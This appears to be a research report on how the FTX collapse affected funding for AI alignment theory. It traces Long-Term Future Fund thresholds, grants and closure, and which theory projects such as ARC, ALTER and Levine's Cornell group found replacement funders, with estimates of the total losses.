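| $1M | Above 2.9 | $120,000 for a new approach to interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained models; $7,500 to help a physics student move into AI safety |
| $5M | 2.5 | $75,000 for nine months of work on safety tests with a senior researcher |
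| $7.5M | 2.0 | $85,000 for a computer science graduate to move into agent foundations |
| $10M | Lower than ever before | $40,000 for a junior software engineer to continue alignment research |

The $85,000 grant is the only one of the 20 that mentions agent foundations. It passes the threshold the fund used before FTX collapsed and fails the ones it used afterwards. The fund would probably have accepted a similar applicant in mid-2022 and rejected them in mid-2023.

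That does not show that the managers rated agent foundations below other subjects. The fictional applicant had already received money to learn machine-learning safety and had produced no substantial results, which would have counted against them in any field. The top group includes someone trained in theory, though their project was about existing models. Bergal, looking back on her time as chair, listed Kosoy's grant among the fund's great ones.

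Zhang described a typical borderline applicant, of a kind the fund saw often, as a student or recent graduate of a leading university who wanted to spend 6 to 12 months on independent research. A well-known researcher might be mentoring the applicant and be excited about the idea, but the fund's managers were not. Zhang thought the median application of this kind was just above the threshold before November 2022 and a bit below 2.5. The first rise in the threshold could therefore decide whether someone hoping to try theoretical research for a year received funding.

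In November 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund published ten more fictional grants, this time based on its most promising recent rejections. Two leaned towards theory:

- $130,000 for a year of independent work that drew on singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how neural networks learn. The applicant also planned to study whether an agent would keep its goals as it changed, and how to define an AI system's willingness to accept correction.
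- $100,000 for 16 months to finish a doctorate, partly on why a system may be unable to work out what a person wants when some of the relevant facts are hidden.

The first applicant had written several well-received posts on alignment, and the second had a notable record in theoretical research. Their rejections are better evidence than the $85,000 example that the shortage deprived the field of competent theorists. The two grants also make up nearly half of the $467,000 that the ten fictional applicants wanted, but this proportion may mean little because the managers chose the examples to interest donors.

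During the worst months, theorists benefited from the fund's preference for alignment over areas such as biosecurity. Zhang said that no manager had objected to giving alignment nearly all of the fund's limited money. Theorists therefore competed mainly with other alignment researchers, including the MATS graduates, many of whom had mentors to vouch for them and experiments they could finish in a few months.

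A year later the Long-Term Future Fund published nine fictional grants close to its funding threshold at the time. They included grants for tests of goal-directed behavior in language models, a book on international law, and standards for DNA synthesis, but none for agent foundations research. Theorists' applications might have been well above the threshold by then, or well below it, or theorists might have stopped applying.

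### Recovery and closure

The donations of late 2023 let the managers lower the threshold again, and by spring 2024 it was back to about its early 2023 level. But figures from the fund's two payout reports show that it was still smaller and harder to get money from than around the time of the collapse.

| | January 2022 to April 2023 | May 2023 to March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Paid out | $12.16M | $5.36M |
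| Average per month | $760,000 | $488,000 |
| Grants paid per month | 20 | 13 |
| Applications accepted | 37.4% | 19.3% |

The average grant stayed at about $37,000 to $38,000, so the fund saved money by supporting fewer people. Zhang and colleagues also reported that the fund had set a stricter standard for interpretability projects because other funders and employers had become interested in them. The stricter standard was meant partly to encourage safety research on other agendas, which could have helped theorists a little.

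Spending never returned to $1 million a month for long. According to EA Funds, the LTFF made more than 820 grants, worth just under $35 million in total, between 2017 and its closure in 2026. Half of that money went out in the 27 months covered by the table, leaving $17.5 million for the years before 2022 and the 28 months from April 2024 to July 2026. At $1 million a month, those 28 months alone would have cost $28 million.

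The fund also never found a full-time chair. Parikh took over from Bergal, at first as interim chair, while still running the rest of EA Funds. On 1 July 2025, EA Funds merged with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Caleb, Zach and Oscar explained in *EA Funds and CEA are merging* that Effective Ventures, the charity that housed both, was winding down, and that they had decided to leave it as one organisation. The departure took longer than the merger. Zach and Oscar (2026) wrote in *Building sustainable momentum* that the LTFF had been in "maintenance mode" while the Centre looked for someone to lead it, and that they expected to relaunch it with a new name and scope.

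By mid-August 2026 the managers had decided to close the fund instead, though this time it was not short of money and still had about $3.7 million. In EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, Parikh explained that many other funders had entered AI safety since 2017 and that he and his colleagues had other work they thought more valuable. He also described a legal obstacle that particularly affected independent researchers. Some of the grants he was most excited about, including grants to individuals rather than organisations, created legal complications for the Centre for Effective Altruism. They took up a disproportionate amount of time, and he had begun to limit what he would consider.

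The managers planned to spend about $2.8 million of the balance on existing applications and other long-term projects, mostly through Lightcone Commons, a new funding platform run by Habryka's organisation. The platform uses the same selection method as the Survival and Flourishing Fund, accepts applications from individuals, and was expected to give away $15 million to $25 million in its first round. Its donors included Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz. The remaining $0.9 million or so went to the Transformative AI Fund, which EA Funds opened to replace the LTFF. The LTFF no longer accepts applications or donations.

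The Transformative AI Fund is new and has different staff, and Parikh wanted it to have a different name so that people would judge it on its own record. Its head, Lowe Lundin, works on it full time, whereas the LTFF's managers could rarely give their fund that much time. It plans to accept applications at any time and make grants typically below $150,000. People had long complained that the LTFF was slow to answer applicants. The median wait was 29 days, but the average was 54 because some applicants waited much longer. The funding shortage lengthened waits in 2023, as managers held applications back in the hope of more donations or looked for another funder. Lundin's team has made speed a priority but declined to name a target until it could meet one, and warned of longer waits in the first few months.

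Independent theorists can apply to the new fund, but it especially wants to help founders start organisations, because Lundin's team expects a lot of new money to reach AI safety and believes the field has too few organisations to spend it. A mathematician who needs a salary and doesn't want to hire anyone is a worse fit for that plan than for the LTFF's original role of paying individuals.

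## Which projects found other funders?

The three projects with the strongest claim to be alignment theory were all still running in 2026. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had a matching grant from another funder, dated the month FTX failed. The Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER) took about a year to refill its mathematician post. Lionel Levine's group at Cornell found less than a quarter of the money the Future Fund had promised it. Independent researchers are much harder to trace, and the two whose later work is known had moved to other subjects.

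An FTX grant counts here as fully replaced if later grants for similar work total at least as much, and as partly replaced if the known ones total less. Funders almost never wrote that they were replacing FTX money, so most of the links below are inferences from dates, amounts and subjects.

### ARC already had other donors

ARC had spent little of its $1.25 million from the FTX Foundation when FTX went bankrupt. Open Philanthropy then gave ARC the same amount over two years, in a grant titled "General Support (November 2022)".

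Open Philanthropy's description of the grant does not mention FTX, and its staff could have agreed to the grant before the bankruptcy on 11 November. But if the grant was not a replacement for the FTX money, the identical amount would be a strange coincidence. A replacement grant to ARC would also have fit the exception for urgent grants in Open Philanthropy's spending pause that month.

Open Philanthropy had already given ARC $265,000 in March 2022. Jaan Tallinn had given much more. Longterm Wiki's online database entry *Alignment Research Center* lists $2.52 million of grants to ARC, mostly from 2022, with about 87% of the money coming from Tallinn. That total excludes the FTX money and the November grant. Including them, ARC raised about $5 million, a quarter of it from FTX. Losing that quarter would have hurt ARC, but it was never in danger of closing.

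ARC's team that tested language models for dangerous abilities has since become a separate organisation, METR, while ARC kept the theoretical research. ARC's founder, Paul Christiano, left for a time and has returned as executive director. In *Returning to ARC* he wrote that he would spend the next six months on its central research agenda and that the organisation would probably grow rapidly.

That agenda aims to explain what a neural network does by analysing its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. One test is to estimate a network's average output. The obvious method is sampling, or running the network on many random inputs and averaging the results. The Alignment Research Center is looking for methods that compete with sampling but work from the network's structure, and it has launched a public contest to improve its own methods. If such methods worked on large systems, they might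 reveal a failure that occurs once in a billion inputs, which sampling would almost certainly miss.

### Less money for Levine's group

Open Philanthropy granted Levine $342,645, or 23% of the $1.5 million the Future Fund had announced. It is unclear whether FTX had paid any of the original sum. It is also unclear when the new grant began, because Open Philanthropy published its description without a date. Levine's group thanked Open Philanthropy for partial support in *EigenBench* (2025), a paper on measuring how well AI models follow a set of values. If that support came from the same grant, Levine had it by September 2025.

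Some evidence suggests the Levine grant was not a direct replacement. Open Philanthropy mentioned the call for affected Future Fund grantees when describing its grant to Tom Goldstein at Maryland, but not when describing Levine's. The two grants were almost the same size, and Open Philanthropy may simply have considered about $350,000 suitable for a professor with a small group.

The purpose also changed a little. The Future Fund had specified "alignment theory research", whereas Open Philanthropy described its grant as being for research related to alignment and safety, which also covers experiments. *EigenBench* presents a behavioral measure and validates it with human data collected for that purpose. So the Cornell money was only partly replaced, and some of the new money went to work other than theory.

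Levine could absorb the loss better than most recipients because he had a permanent post. The FTX grant would have paid mainly for students and collaborators, and he still has plenty of both. Math+AI @ Cornell, a lab where small groups of students and faculty work together, listed him as a mentor on four projects in spring 2026. In one, the group is trying to define an AI agent's motivations in terms of the smallest changes to its environment or training that would alter its behavior. In another, the group studies a language model that repeatedly deletes one word of a text and fills the gap. At low temperature, a setting that makes the model stick to its most likely choices, the text gets trapped in certain states. The other two projects are about facial expressions as a training signal and the incentives behind AI benchmarks.

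He has also returned to pure theory. In a survey dated September 2026, Levine invites other mathematicians into the field and offers them open problems, the first of which is squarely agent foundations. It starts from a program called FairBot, which cooperates with another program only if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. Two FairBots seem to be stuck, since each is waiting for a proof about the other. A result in logic called Löb's theorem gets them out:

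1. The theorem concerns any statement P. If a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", then it can prove P itself.
2. Let P be "both FairBots cooperate".
3. If a proof of P exists, each FairBot will eventually find it and cooperate, which makes P true. The system can prove this, so the condition in step 1 holds.
4. Therefore P has a proof, and the two programs cooperate.

A real program cannot search forever. Two copies of a program that checks only proofs up to some length k still cooperate if k is large enough. Levine asks how large k must be. While checking the problem, OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol found a gap in the published proof of the limited-search version. The proof's author, Andrew Critch, corrected one of its assumptions in July 2026.

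Levine drafted the survey with Anthropic's Claude, and a later Claude model wrote about 200 pages of candidate problems in one night. This help costs far less than a doctoral student, so a grant of $342,645 may go further in 2026 than it would have in 2022, though someone still has to decide which pages are worth reading.

### ALTER fills its post again

The Future Fund's $200,000 regrant to ALTER was meant to fund a mathematician to work on Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda. ALTER had already hired Vadim Weinstein when FTX failed. In early 2023, ALTER reported that he was working with Kosoy, that it was trying to replace his FTX grant, and that potential funders had shown strong interest.

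ALTER could not collect grants that other funders had already approved, because its Israeli bank had reacted to the FTX grant by barring it from receiving any money from international organisations. Even if those grants arrived, ALTER expected to have only enough to operate until the end of 2023, a year less than it had planned. It had largely solved the banking problem by the middle of the year.

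At least one of ALTER's two FTX grants had been paid by then. The news site eJewishPhilanthropy reported that an FTX donation about as large as ALTER's annual budget was in ALTER's account. ALTER had spent or committed about a third of the original grant before the bankruptcy. It stopped spending the money and moved it to a separate account. It later reached a settlement with the FTX estate and returned the unspent money.

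The first replacement was money promised through a donor lottery by mid-2023 for a researcher on Kosoy's agenda, according to ALTER (2023). In a donor lottery, people pool their donations and a random draw picks one of them to direct the whole pool. Someone who puts in $5,000 might have a 5% chance of directing $100,000. On average they direct as much as they put in, but the winner has a good reason to spend weeks looking for the best use of the money. The winner also doesn't need anyone else's agreement, which helps a project that few people can judge.

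Weinstein did not stay in the post. ALTER wrote that its first hire for the agenda had been "not as successful as hoped", and that Kosoy would give more guidance and hire people only once their plans were concrete. It did not blame the funding, though months of uncertainty probably did not help. By the end of 2023, a new mathematician, Gergely Szucs, was working on the agenda through a separate project in the United States, which employed him. ALTER had also won $316,900 for learning theory from Lightspeed Grants, a new funding round.

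The FTX regrant was meant to last one and a half to three years, so it was worth between $67,000 and $133,000 a year. The Lightspeed grant alone was more than 1.5 times the size of the whole regrant. The post's funding was fully replaced after about a year, but a different person filled the post.

Szucs left in 2025 for interests outside mathematics and alignment, but the agenda had grown by then. Alex Appel, Kosoy's collaborator on infra-Bayesianism, had joined in 2024 and presented a paper at COLT, a leading conference on learning theory, in 2025. ALTER (2025) announced that Kosoy's team had become a separate organisation. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, a funding request from around this time, Kosoy put the team's spending over the past year at about $400,000. The money came from the donor lottery, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), the Long-Term Future Fund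 (LTFF), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research.

British public money has since become one of the team's main sources of funding. ALTER (2026) reported that Kosoy's salary and her research team were funded until about the end of 2027 by Open Philanthropy, ARIA and the UK's AI Security Institute. Such funding is competitive. The institute received more than 800 applications to its alignment fund and chose 60 grantees in the first round.

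### Kosoy's own stipend

The LTFF's two-year grant of $100,000 to Kosoy, which MIRI matched, probably came before FTX's bankruptcy and so was probably not a response to the lost funding. The payout report by Bergal and colleagues gives no date for the grant, but the report covers January 2022 to April 2023, and about ten of those sixteen months came before the bankruptcy. However, Kosoy's previous grant from the fund dated from the last quarter of 2020. If that one also lasted two years, the next would have been due close to the time FTX failed.

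FTX had never paid Kosoy's stipend, so the LTFF was not replacing lost funding and the exact date matters little. The LTFF grant mattered because it let Kosoy, the only person who could direct the agenda, keep her income while ALTER looked for money to pay her colleague. If FTX had supported both of them, the project might well have stopped.

Kosoy's income was still less secure than having two funders might suggest. ALTER reported that by mid-2024 MIRI was moving away from mathematical work, and that ALTER's main hope for funding was ARIA's new program. The LTFF has since closed. Within four years, both institutions that supported Kosoy through the collapse had stopped funding this kind of work, and newer ones had taken their place.

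### Tallinn's money and Manifund

Lightspeed and SFF both spent mainly Jaan Tallinn's money. SFF grew a great deal after FTX failed. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a survey last updated in January 2025, puts SFF's spending on AI safety at about $30 million in 2023 and $53 million in total since 2019. That includes Lightspeed, which aimed to distribute $5 million in its first round. Lightcone Infrastructure, a former FTX grantee, ran Lightspeed. If Lightspeed distributed the full $5 million, the ALTER grant was about 6% of it, a large share for one mathematical agenda.

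The two rounds overlapped. SFF's advisers recommended $339,900 for ALTER, to be used first for general expenses and then for learning theory, but SFF counted Lightspeed's $316,900 grant towards that figure and paid only the remaining $23,000. The Lightspeed grant was reserved for learning theory, so ALTER could not use it for general expenses. ALTER's core work was short of money in 2024, even though its most speculative project was well funded.

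SFF also supported several other former FTX recipients in 2023. It gave $325,000 to ARC's evaluations team and $341,000 to AI Impacts, a forecasting group that had received $250,000 from the Future Fund for a survey of AI experts. Neither grant was for theory. The theory-leaning groups it funded that year were mostly much smaller. Longterm Wiki's *General Support of ACS* lists $55,000 for Orthogonal, $58,000 for a research group in Prague and $269,000 for Holtman Systems Research. None of these groups is on the Future Fund's public list, so the grants show that SFF was willing to fund theory but not that it replaced lost FTX funding.

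SFF could replace FTX's money more easily for organisations than for individuals. Its median AI safety grant was $100,000, compared with $25,000 at the LTFF, and a theorist usually needed a charity to receive the money, as Kosoy had in ALTER. A researcher with a $40,000 regrant and no employer would have had to find such a charity, then wait for the next round.

Manifund came closest to the Future Fund's method. It grew out of Manifold Markets, a forecasting company. The Future Fund had approved $1.5 million for Manifold, a third of it for an experiment in charitable giving. Manifund began regranting in 2023, on a far smaller scale than the Future Fund. It made its grants public and let anyone post a request for donations.

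At least one theory project got money this way. *Understanding Trust project update* describes work done in 2025 with Manifund support, including a research agenda explored with four less experienced researchers. By contrast, Kosoy's request for money to hire a third researcher raised $0 and attracted no comments. Donors browsing a website probably could not assess her work, and no regrantor took it up. Poor quality is an unlikely explanation, since she had a long publication record and had persuaded at least five other funders. Regranting works for obscure theory only if a regrantor understands it or trusts someone who does.

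### Borderline cases

The closest match in subject is a grant to Daniel Brown at the University of Utah. The Future Fund had announced $280,000 for research on checking whether an AI system's values match a person's. Longterm Wiki's *University of Utah* lists a $140,000 Open Philanthropy grant to Brown for the same problem. That is exactly half the FTX figure, so it is plausible that Open Philanthropy meant to replace part of the FTX funding, but its description of the grant does not mention FTX.

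The FTX Future Fund had promised AI Safety Support $200,000 for coaching, events and research training. Open Philanthropy supported the organisation in February 2023, three months after the collapse. It later added $146,165, though this money was for ARENA, a course that teaches machine-learning skills to people interested in AI safety and prepares them for experimental work. ARENA was still running in 2026, and Levine recommends it in his survey for the engineering side of the field.

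AI Safety Camp, which had been promised $290,000, also survived. The four researchers on the *Understanding Trust* project joined through the camp in spring 2025, and two of them went on to co-author a theory paper. It is unclear how the camp replaced the money, or whether it did, since an organisation can keep going for some time by paying its staff less or meeting online.

Lightcone had already spent its FTX grants, so afterwards it needed money for the settlement. Tallinn and a company associated with SFF provided $1.7 million, but Tallinn planned to withhold up to $1.29 million from later grants, so as little as $410,000 may turn out to be extra money. Lightcone still runs LessWrong in 2026 and has become a grantmaker again with Lightcone Commons.

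Other funders only partly replaced ALTER's second FTX grant, which was $320,000 for academic outreach and policy work. In 2025, Open Philanthropy and two donors connected with SFF gave ALTER new grants, but only for AI policy, which is now its main activity.

### Independent researchers

There is little record of whether grantees without an institution found other funders. The Future Fund's list includes three of them, with short grants for AI safety or alignment research.

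Thomas Kwa, whose grant was for three months, was the first author of METR's 2025 report on the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, which is measurement rather than theory. Aaron Scher's grant was for a summer. SPAR, a program that pairs newcomers with mentors, lists him at MIRI with a project on how an international agreement might monitor AI chip production. David Xu's later work is unknown.

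These grants were too short to show much about whether other funders would replace FTX's money. All three were on the list by late July 2022, and Scher's summer was over before FTX failed. Kwa's three months probably were too. They lost the chance of a second grant from the same source. Both went on to useful jobs in AI safety, but neither is now an independent theorist. They may have preferred the jobs, and nothing suggests that either of them left theory for lack of money.

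In the first weeks after the collapse, Nonlinear, a small nonprofit that had also been promised FTX money, offered emergency grants of less than $10,000 to Future Fund grantees in financial crisis. A grant of that size would cover a month or two of living expenses, but it could not have saved Korbinian Kettnaker's doctorate at Cambridge.

### The cases side by side

| Recipient | FTX grant | Paid? | Next known funding | In 2026 | Result |
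|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | $1.25M | Yes, later returned | Open Philanthropy, $1.25M, November 2022 | Theory of neural networks | Fully replaced |
| ALTER, post on Kosoy's agenda | $200,000 | Unclear which of ALTER's two grants arrived | Donor lottery, mid-2023; Lightspeed, $316,900, late 2023 | Separate team with funding to about the end of 2027 | Fully replaced |
| Levine, Cornell | $1.5M | Unknown | Open Philanthropy, $342,645, probably by September 2025 | Theory and experiments with students | Partly replaced |
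| Brown, Utah | $280,000 | Unknown | Open Philanthropy, $140,000, date unknown | Unknown | Partly replaced |
| ALTER, general grant | $320,000 | Unclear, as above | SFF, $23,000, late 2023; policy grants from 2025 | Mainly AI policy | Partly replaced |
| Lightcone | About $4M | Yes, about half returned | Tallinn and an associated company, $1.7M for the settlement | LessWrong, Lighthaven and grantmaking | Partly replaced |
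| AI Safety Support | $200,000 | Unknown | Open Philanthropy, February 2023, amount unknown; later $146,165 | ARENA continues | Partly replaced |
| AI Safety Camp | $290,000 | Unknown | Unknown | Last known camp in spring 2025 | Unknown |
| Thomas Kwa | $37,500 | Unknown | Work with METR by 2025 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Aaron Scher | $28,500 | Unknown | Post at MIRI | AI governance | Unknown |
| David Xu | $50,000 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
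| Korbinian Kettnaker | $158,000 | No | None by February 2023 | Unknown | Ended |

### What the survivors had in common

The best predictor of recovery seems to be an existing relationship with a funder that survived. Open Philanthropy, Tallinn and the LTFF had all supported ARC before November 2022, and the LTFF had been paying Kosoy since 2020. A funder that has already assessed someone can approve another grant quickly. This mattered that winter because Open Philanthropy had one person reading most of the technical applications. If this explanation is right, the Future Fund's most original grants were the hardest to replace, because it had deliberately looked for people whom other donors did not support.

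Institutional support also helped. Cornell kept paying Levine's salary. ALTER could sign a settlement with the estate, hold a grant until it found the right mathematician, and hire a second one when the first did not work out. When an independent researcher's grant falls through, there is no position for someone else to fill. But an affiliation was not enough for Kettnaker, because Cambridge expected him to bring his own funding.

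ARC and ALTER both had unspent FTX money and decided not to use it, so it paid for no research after the bankruptcy. But it made cutting ties with FTX much cheaper, because they could return what they still had. Lightcone, by contrast, had to find new money for work it had already finished.

The effect of reputation is harder to separate from the other factors. ARC's founder was one of the best-known people in the field, which surely helped. Very few funders could follow Kosoy's mathematics, so she got by on references and a handful of people willing to trust them, but her reputation did not help her with strangers on Manifund.

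Twelve cases are too few to test any of this properly, and only three of them are clearly theory projects. Even if only half of all FTX-funded theory projects had survived, three chosen at random would all be survivors one time in eight. With a survival rate of 37%, this would still happen about one time in twenty.

ARC, ALTER and Cornell are not a random sample. They are easy to trace because they publish updates and papers, and organisations that do so are also the most likely to find money. People who give up research rarely announce it. Kettnaker's story is known because a Reuters reporter interviewed him. The Future Fund never published about 40 of its 60 AI regrants, and the people who received them could have done much worse than those in the table.

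Some of them may also have done better than the records show. Between January 2022 and April 2023, 52 LTFF grantees asked the fund not to publish reports on their grants, which averaged about $27,000. A theorist who lost a regrant and lived on one of these grants instead would be as hard to find as one who quit.

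## How much theoretical and independent work lost its support?

Nobody has published a count of the alignment research that lost its funding when FTX failed, but the surviving records allow a rough estimate. The collapse cut off between $1.5 million and $10 million of FTX money for alignment theory. Other funders replaced some of it, leaving recipients between $0.4 million and $8 million short. Other funders also raised their standards, and so turned down applicants who had never held an FTX grant. These applicants probably outnumbered the FTX grantees left without funding, though few were theorists.

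### The FTX money that stopped

The table shows, in millions of dollars, the gross loss (all the FTX funding for theory that stopped) and the net loss (what remained after other funders paid for similar work).

| Source of the loss | Gross, low | Gross, high | Net, low | Net, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levine's group at Cornell | 0.75 | 1.50 | 0.41 | 1.16 |
| ARC | 0.63 | 1.25 | 0 | 0 |
| ALTER's mathematician | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
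| Ten doubtful grants on the public list | 0 | 1.53 | 0 | 1.53 |
| Unpublished AI regrants | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Grants approved after mid-June | 0 | 1.80 | 0 | 1.80 |
| Regrant budgets nobody had used | 0 | 2.55 | 0 | 2.55 |
| Total | 1.5 | 9.8 | 0.4 | 8.0 |

The low figures are based on four assumptions: Cornell had received half its grant and kept it, only half of ARC's grant was for theory, ALTER had already used a third of the mathematician's money, and no other theory project lost anything.

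The high figures assume the reverse wherever the records are silent:

- Nobody had spent any of the money, and all ten doubtful grants were for theory.
- A third of the roughly $3 million in unpublished AI regrants, leaving out the student grants, went to theorists.
- Theory received 15% of the AI money approved after mid-June. Stephen McAleese's survey, *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, puts the Fund's AI safety grants at about $32 million by August 2022, which is $12 million more than the Fund had reported in June.
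- Theory would also have received 15% of the $17 million or so that regrantors might still have given to AI projects.
- Apart from the known replacements for ARC, ALTER and Cornell, nobody found other funding.

The case for counting the unused regrant budgets is the weakest, because no particular researcher had been promised that money. Without them, the high figures fall to $7.3 million gross and $5.5 million net. The true gross loss is probably nearer the middle of the range. Theory likely made up 9% to 15% of the Fund's AI grants. That share of $32 million is $2.9 million to $4.8 million, and researchers had already spent some of it by November.

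The only well-documented net loss is the Cornell shortfall of $0.4 million to $1.2 million. At $100,000 a year for a theorist, that is four to twelve years of one person's work. The high estimate of the net loss would be 80 years of work, but most of it depends on grants that nobody outside the Fund has seen.

The field could still have lost funding even with a net loss of zero for ARC. If Open Philanthropy's $1.25 million replaced the FTX grant, that money was no longer available for something else. Any funder that replaces a lost grant without increasing its total spending has less left for other applicants.

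Somewhere between zero and about 20 independent AI researchers lost an FTX grant made by mid-June, and later grants could add a few more. The three independent researchers on the public list had short grants that had probably ended before the bankruptcy, so none of them clearly lost money they had been promised. The upper figure assumes that each of the 20 or so unpublished AI regrants that did not go to students was one person's income.

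One of the three, Thomas Kwa, did some theory afterwards. In October 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund paid him and Drake Thomas $14,880 each for work they had already done on the effects of selecting very hard on an imperfect measure. Suppose a measured score is the true value plus an independent error. If extreme errors are much more common than extreme true values, the top scorers are mostly those with the largest errors, and their true values are on average hardly better than anyone else's. The same problem could affect any AI system trained to maximise a score. Two months later the fund gave Kwa $75,000 for six months of work on interpretability and control, so he did find funding as an independent researcher, but most of it was for a different subject.

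### Theory grants before and after November 2022

The LTFF's records allow a direct comparison. EA Funds' *Grants Database* lists 1,591 grants made between 2017 and 2025. Visitors can filter it only by fund, date, recipient and size, so finding the theory grants means reading the descriptions one at a time. The LTFF's two payout reports, the first by Bergal and colleagues, give a date and a short description for most grants from January 2022 to April 2024.

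The table below counts a grant as theory if its description names mathematical or conceptual alignment research and little else. It excludes training programs and events. It also excludes November 2022, because some of that month's decisions came before the bankruptcy and some after.

| | January to October 2022 | December 2022 to April 2023 | May 2023 to April 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 10 months | 5 months | 12 months |
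| Theory grants | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Value | $406,000 | $209,000 | $280,000 |
| Value per month | $41,000 | $42,000 | $23,000 |
| Share of all listed grants | 4% | 9% | 3% |
| Share of all listed money | 6% | 8% | 6% |

Support for theory did not fall immediately. In the first five months after the bankruptcy, the LTFF made theory grants twice as often as before, though they were smaller. Tamsin Leake received $30,000 for six months of work on agent foundations, Matt MacDermott $24,000 for three months in the same field, and Alex Altair $8,000 to develop a mathematical framework for optimisation. Vanessa Kosoy's $100,000 grant is listed under April 2023, so the fund renewed her stipend after the collapse, not before it as the timing of her previous grant would suggest.

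Support for theory fell when the LTFF itself ran short of money. Between May and October 2023, its only clear theory grants were the two for Kwa and Thomas's finished study, and nobody on the list received money to begin or continue theoretical work. In November the fund gave Cole Wyeth $50,000 towards a doctorate on AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, and how to extend it to agents that can reason about themselves. In January 2024 it gave John Wentworth $200,000 for a year's research on natural abstractions, the idea that different minds studying the same world tend to form the same concepts.

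Wentworth's two grants distort the comparison. The $180,000 he received in September 2022 makes up 44% of the theory money in the first period, and his later grant makes up 71% in the last. Without him, the monthly total falls from about $23,000 to under $7,000.

The counts are also small enough for chance to matter. The first and last periods together contain 11 theory grants. If each grant had been equally likely to fall in any of the 22 months, at least seven would have landed in the first ten months about 18% of the time.

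Applicants usually wrote the grant descriptions, and a one-sentence description can mislead. Nicky Pochinkov's September 2022 grant counts as theory because its description says "theoretical AI alignment research", although his aim was to understand how trained models work. Gergely Szucs's June 2022 grant of $70,000 is excluded because it was for writing an overview of alignment research, although by the end of 2023 he was the mathematician on Kosoy's agenda.

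The pattern is the same under a looser definition of theory that includes grants on shard theory (how training shapes a system's values), modularity in neural networks, value learning, corrigibility and singular learning theory. The monthly totals for the three periods rise to $79,000, $108,000 and $42,000, and theory's share of the money is 12% in the first period and 10% in the last.

The lists also entirely omit 52 grants from the first report and 13 from the second, worth $1.9 million together. Three or four theory grants among them could change the result. More seriously, the LTFF is only one funder, and people were likely to turn to it after losing FTX money, so its theory grants could have risen while theory funding as a whole fell.

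### People turned down because standards rose

A third group of researchers had no FTX grant to lose, but would have received money from another funder if the Future Fund had survived. The LTFF's acceptance rate gives some idea of how many there were. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024) report in *May 2023 to March 2024* that the fund accepted 159 of 825 applications in those eleven months.

A low estimate can be made from only the rise in the fund's threshold at the end of 2022, which would have ruled out 28% of the grants made earlier that year. If the 159 successful applications were 72% of those that would have passed the old threshold, about 221 would have passed, and about 62 applicants lost out.

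If the LTFF had kept the 37.4% acceptance rate from its previous report, it would have accepted about 309 of the 825 applications, 150 more than it did. This is a high estimate because it counts every extra rejection as an effect of FTX's collapse, including those caused by the LTFF's own overspending and its stricter policy on interpretability.

McAleese estimates that about two-thirds of the fund's grants concerned AI safety, so between 40 and 100 of these people probably wanted to work on AI. Not all were independent researchers, since some wanted money for a course, a degree or an event. But even 40 is twice the highest count of independent AI researchers who lost an unpublished FTX grant.

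Few of them would have been theorists. If theory's share of applicants matched its share of grants before the collapse, the low estimate includes about three theorists and $0.1 million. The high estimate, which uses the looser definition of theory, includes about twelve theorists and $0.7 million. Open Philanthropy and other funders must have turned some theorists away too, but they have not published their rejections, so doubling the high figure to account for these is a guess.

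| Loss to alignment theory | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Gross: FTX money that stopped | $1.5M | $9.8M |
| Net: what was left after replacement | $0.4M | $8.0M |
| Displaced: other theorists refused | $0.1M | $1.3M |

The net and displaced losses partly overlap, because some people the LTFF refused may have been former FTX grantees. The displaced loss covers only eleven months, during which the LTFF's funding threshold never returned to its 2022 level.

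### Why the totals recovered and small grants did not

Total funding for AI safety recovered quickly. No single source covers every year consistently, but the main figures are below.

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future Fund, AI safety | None | $32M | None | None | None |
| Open Philanthropy, technical safety | Unknown | $25M | $25M in ten months | $40M | Over $130M expected |
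| Open Philanthropy, all AI safety | Unknown | Unknown | $46M | Unknown | $400M |
| SFF, AI safety | Unknown | $7M | $30M | Unknown | $29M |
| SFF, all causes | $20M | $16M | $33M | $41M | $35M |

Most of the totals in the text of McAleese's survey stop at 2023, when he estimates that Open Philanthropy, SFF and the LTFF gave about $80 million to AI safety. In his chart, giving by the major funders rises by an average of about $13 million a year. He leaves out most academic funding and company spending, and he warns that his $32 million figure for the Future Fund may be too high if the fund never paid many of its grants.

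SFF's rise is the most striking change. An earlier version of *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* put its AI safety grants at about $7 million in 2022, and the current version puts them at about $30 million in 2023. The $23 million increase equals nearly three-quarters of what FTX had given. But 2022 was a low year for SFF, so the comparison exaggerates its growth. A copy of SFF's own totals on Longterm Wiki shows that its spending on all causes fell from 2021 to 2022, then roughly doubled in 2023. For AI grants to have quadrupled, their share of that spending must have risen from under half to about 90%. That is possible, since AI received 86% of roughly $34 million in 2025 according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, but McAleese may also have classified the two years differently.

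AI safety funding was much larger by 2025. The funders with a 2025 figure in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* gave about $540 million that year, with some double counting. Nearly three-quarters of it came from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Even the highest estimate of theory's net loss is about 1.5% of the total. A researcher who lost a $50,000 grant in 2022 could still have nowhere to apply, even though the field's total funding had grown.

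The size of the grants explains much of this. Coefficient Giving gave $400 million in 226 listed grants, an average of almost $1.8 million. SFF's grants averaged about $390,000. Coefficient Giving would have needed nearly 11,000 grants the size of the LTFF's to give away the same amount. Large funders can save staff time by giving more to each organisation, which then hires people. That works well for researchers who want a job on an existing team, but badly for those with an unusual agenda of their own.

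Funders of small grants had not grown in the same way. The LTFF was spending only about $3 million a year, according to the bulletin, a third of its rate around the time of the collapse. Manifund gave about $6 million in 2025, in 234 grants averaging $26,000. Together they provided roughly what the LTFF had once provided alone, while Open Philanthropy's technical safety budget was on course to be five times larger than in 2022.

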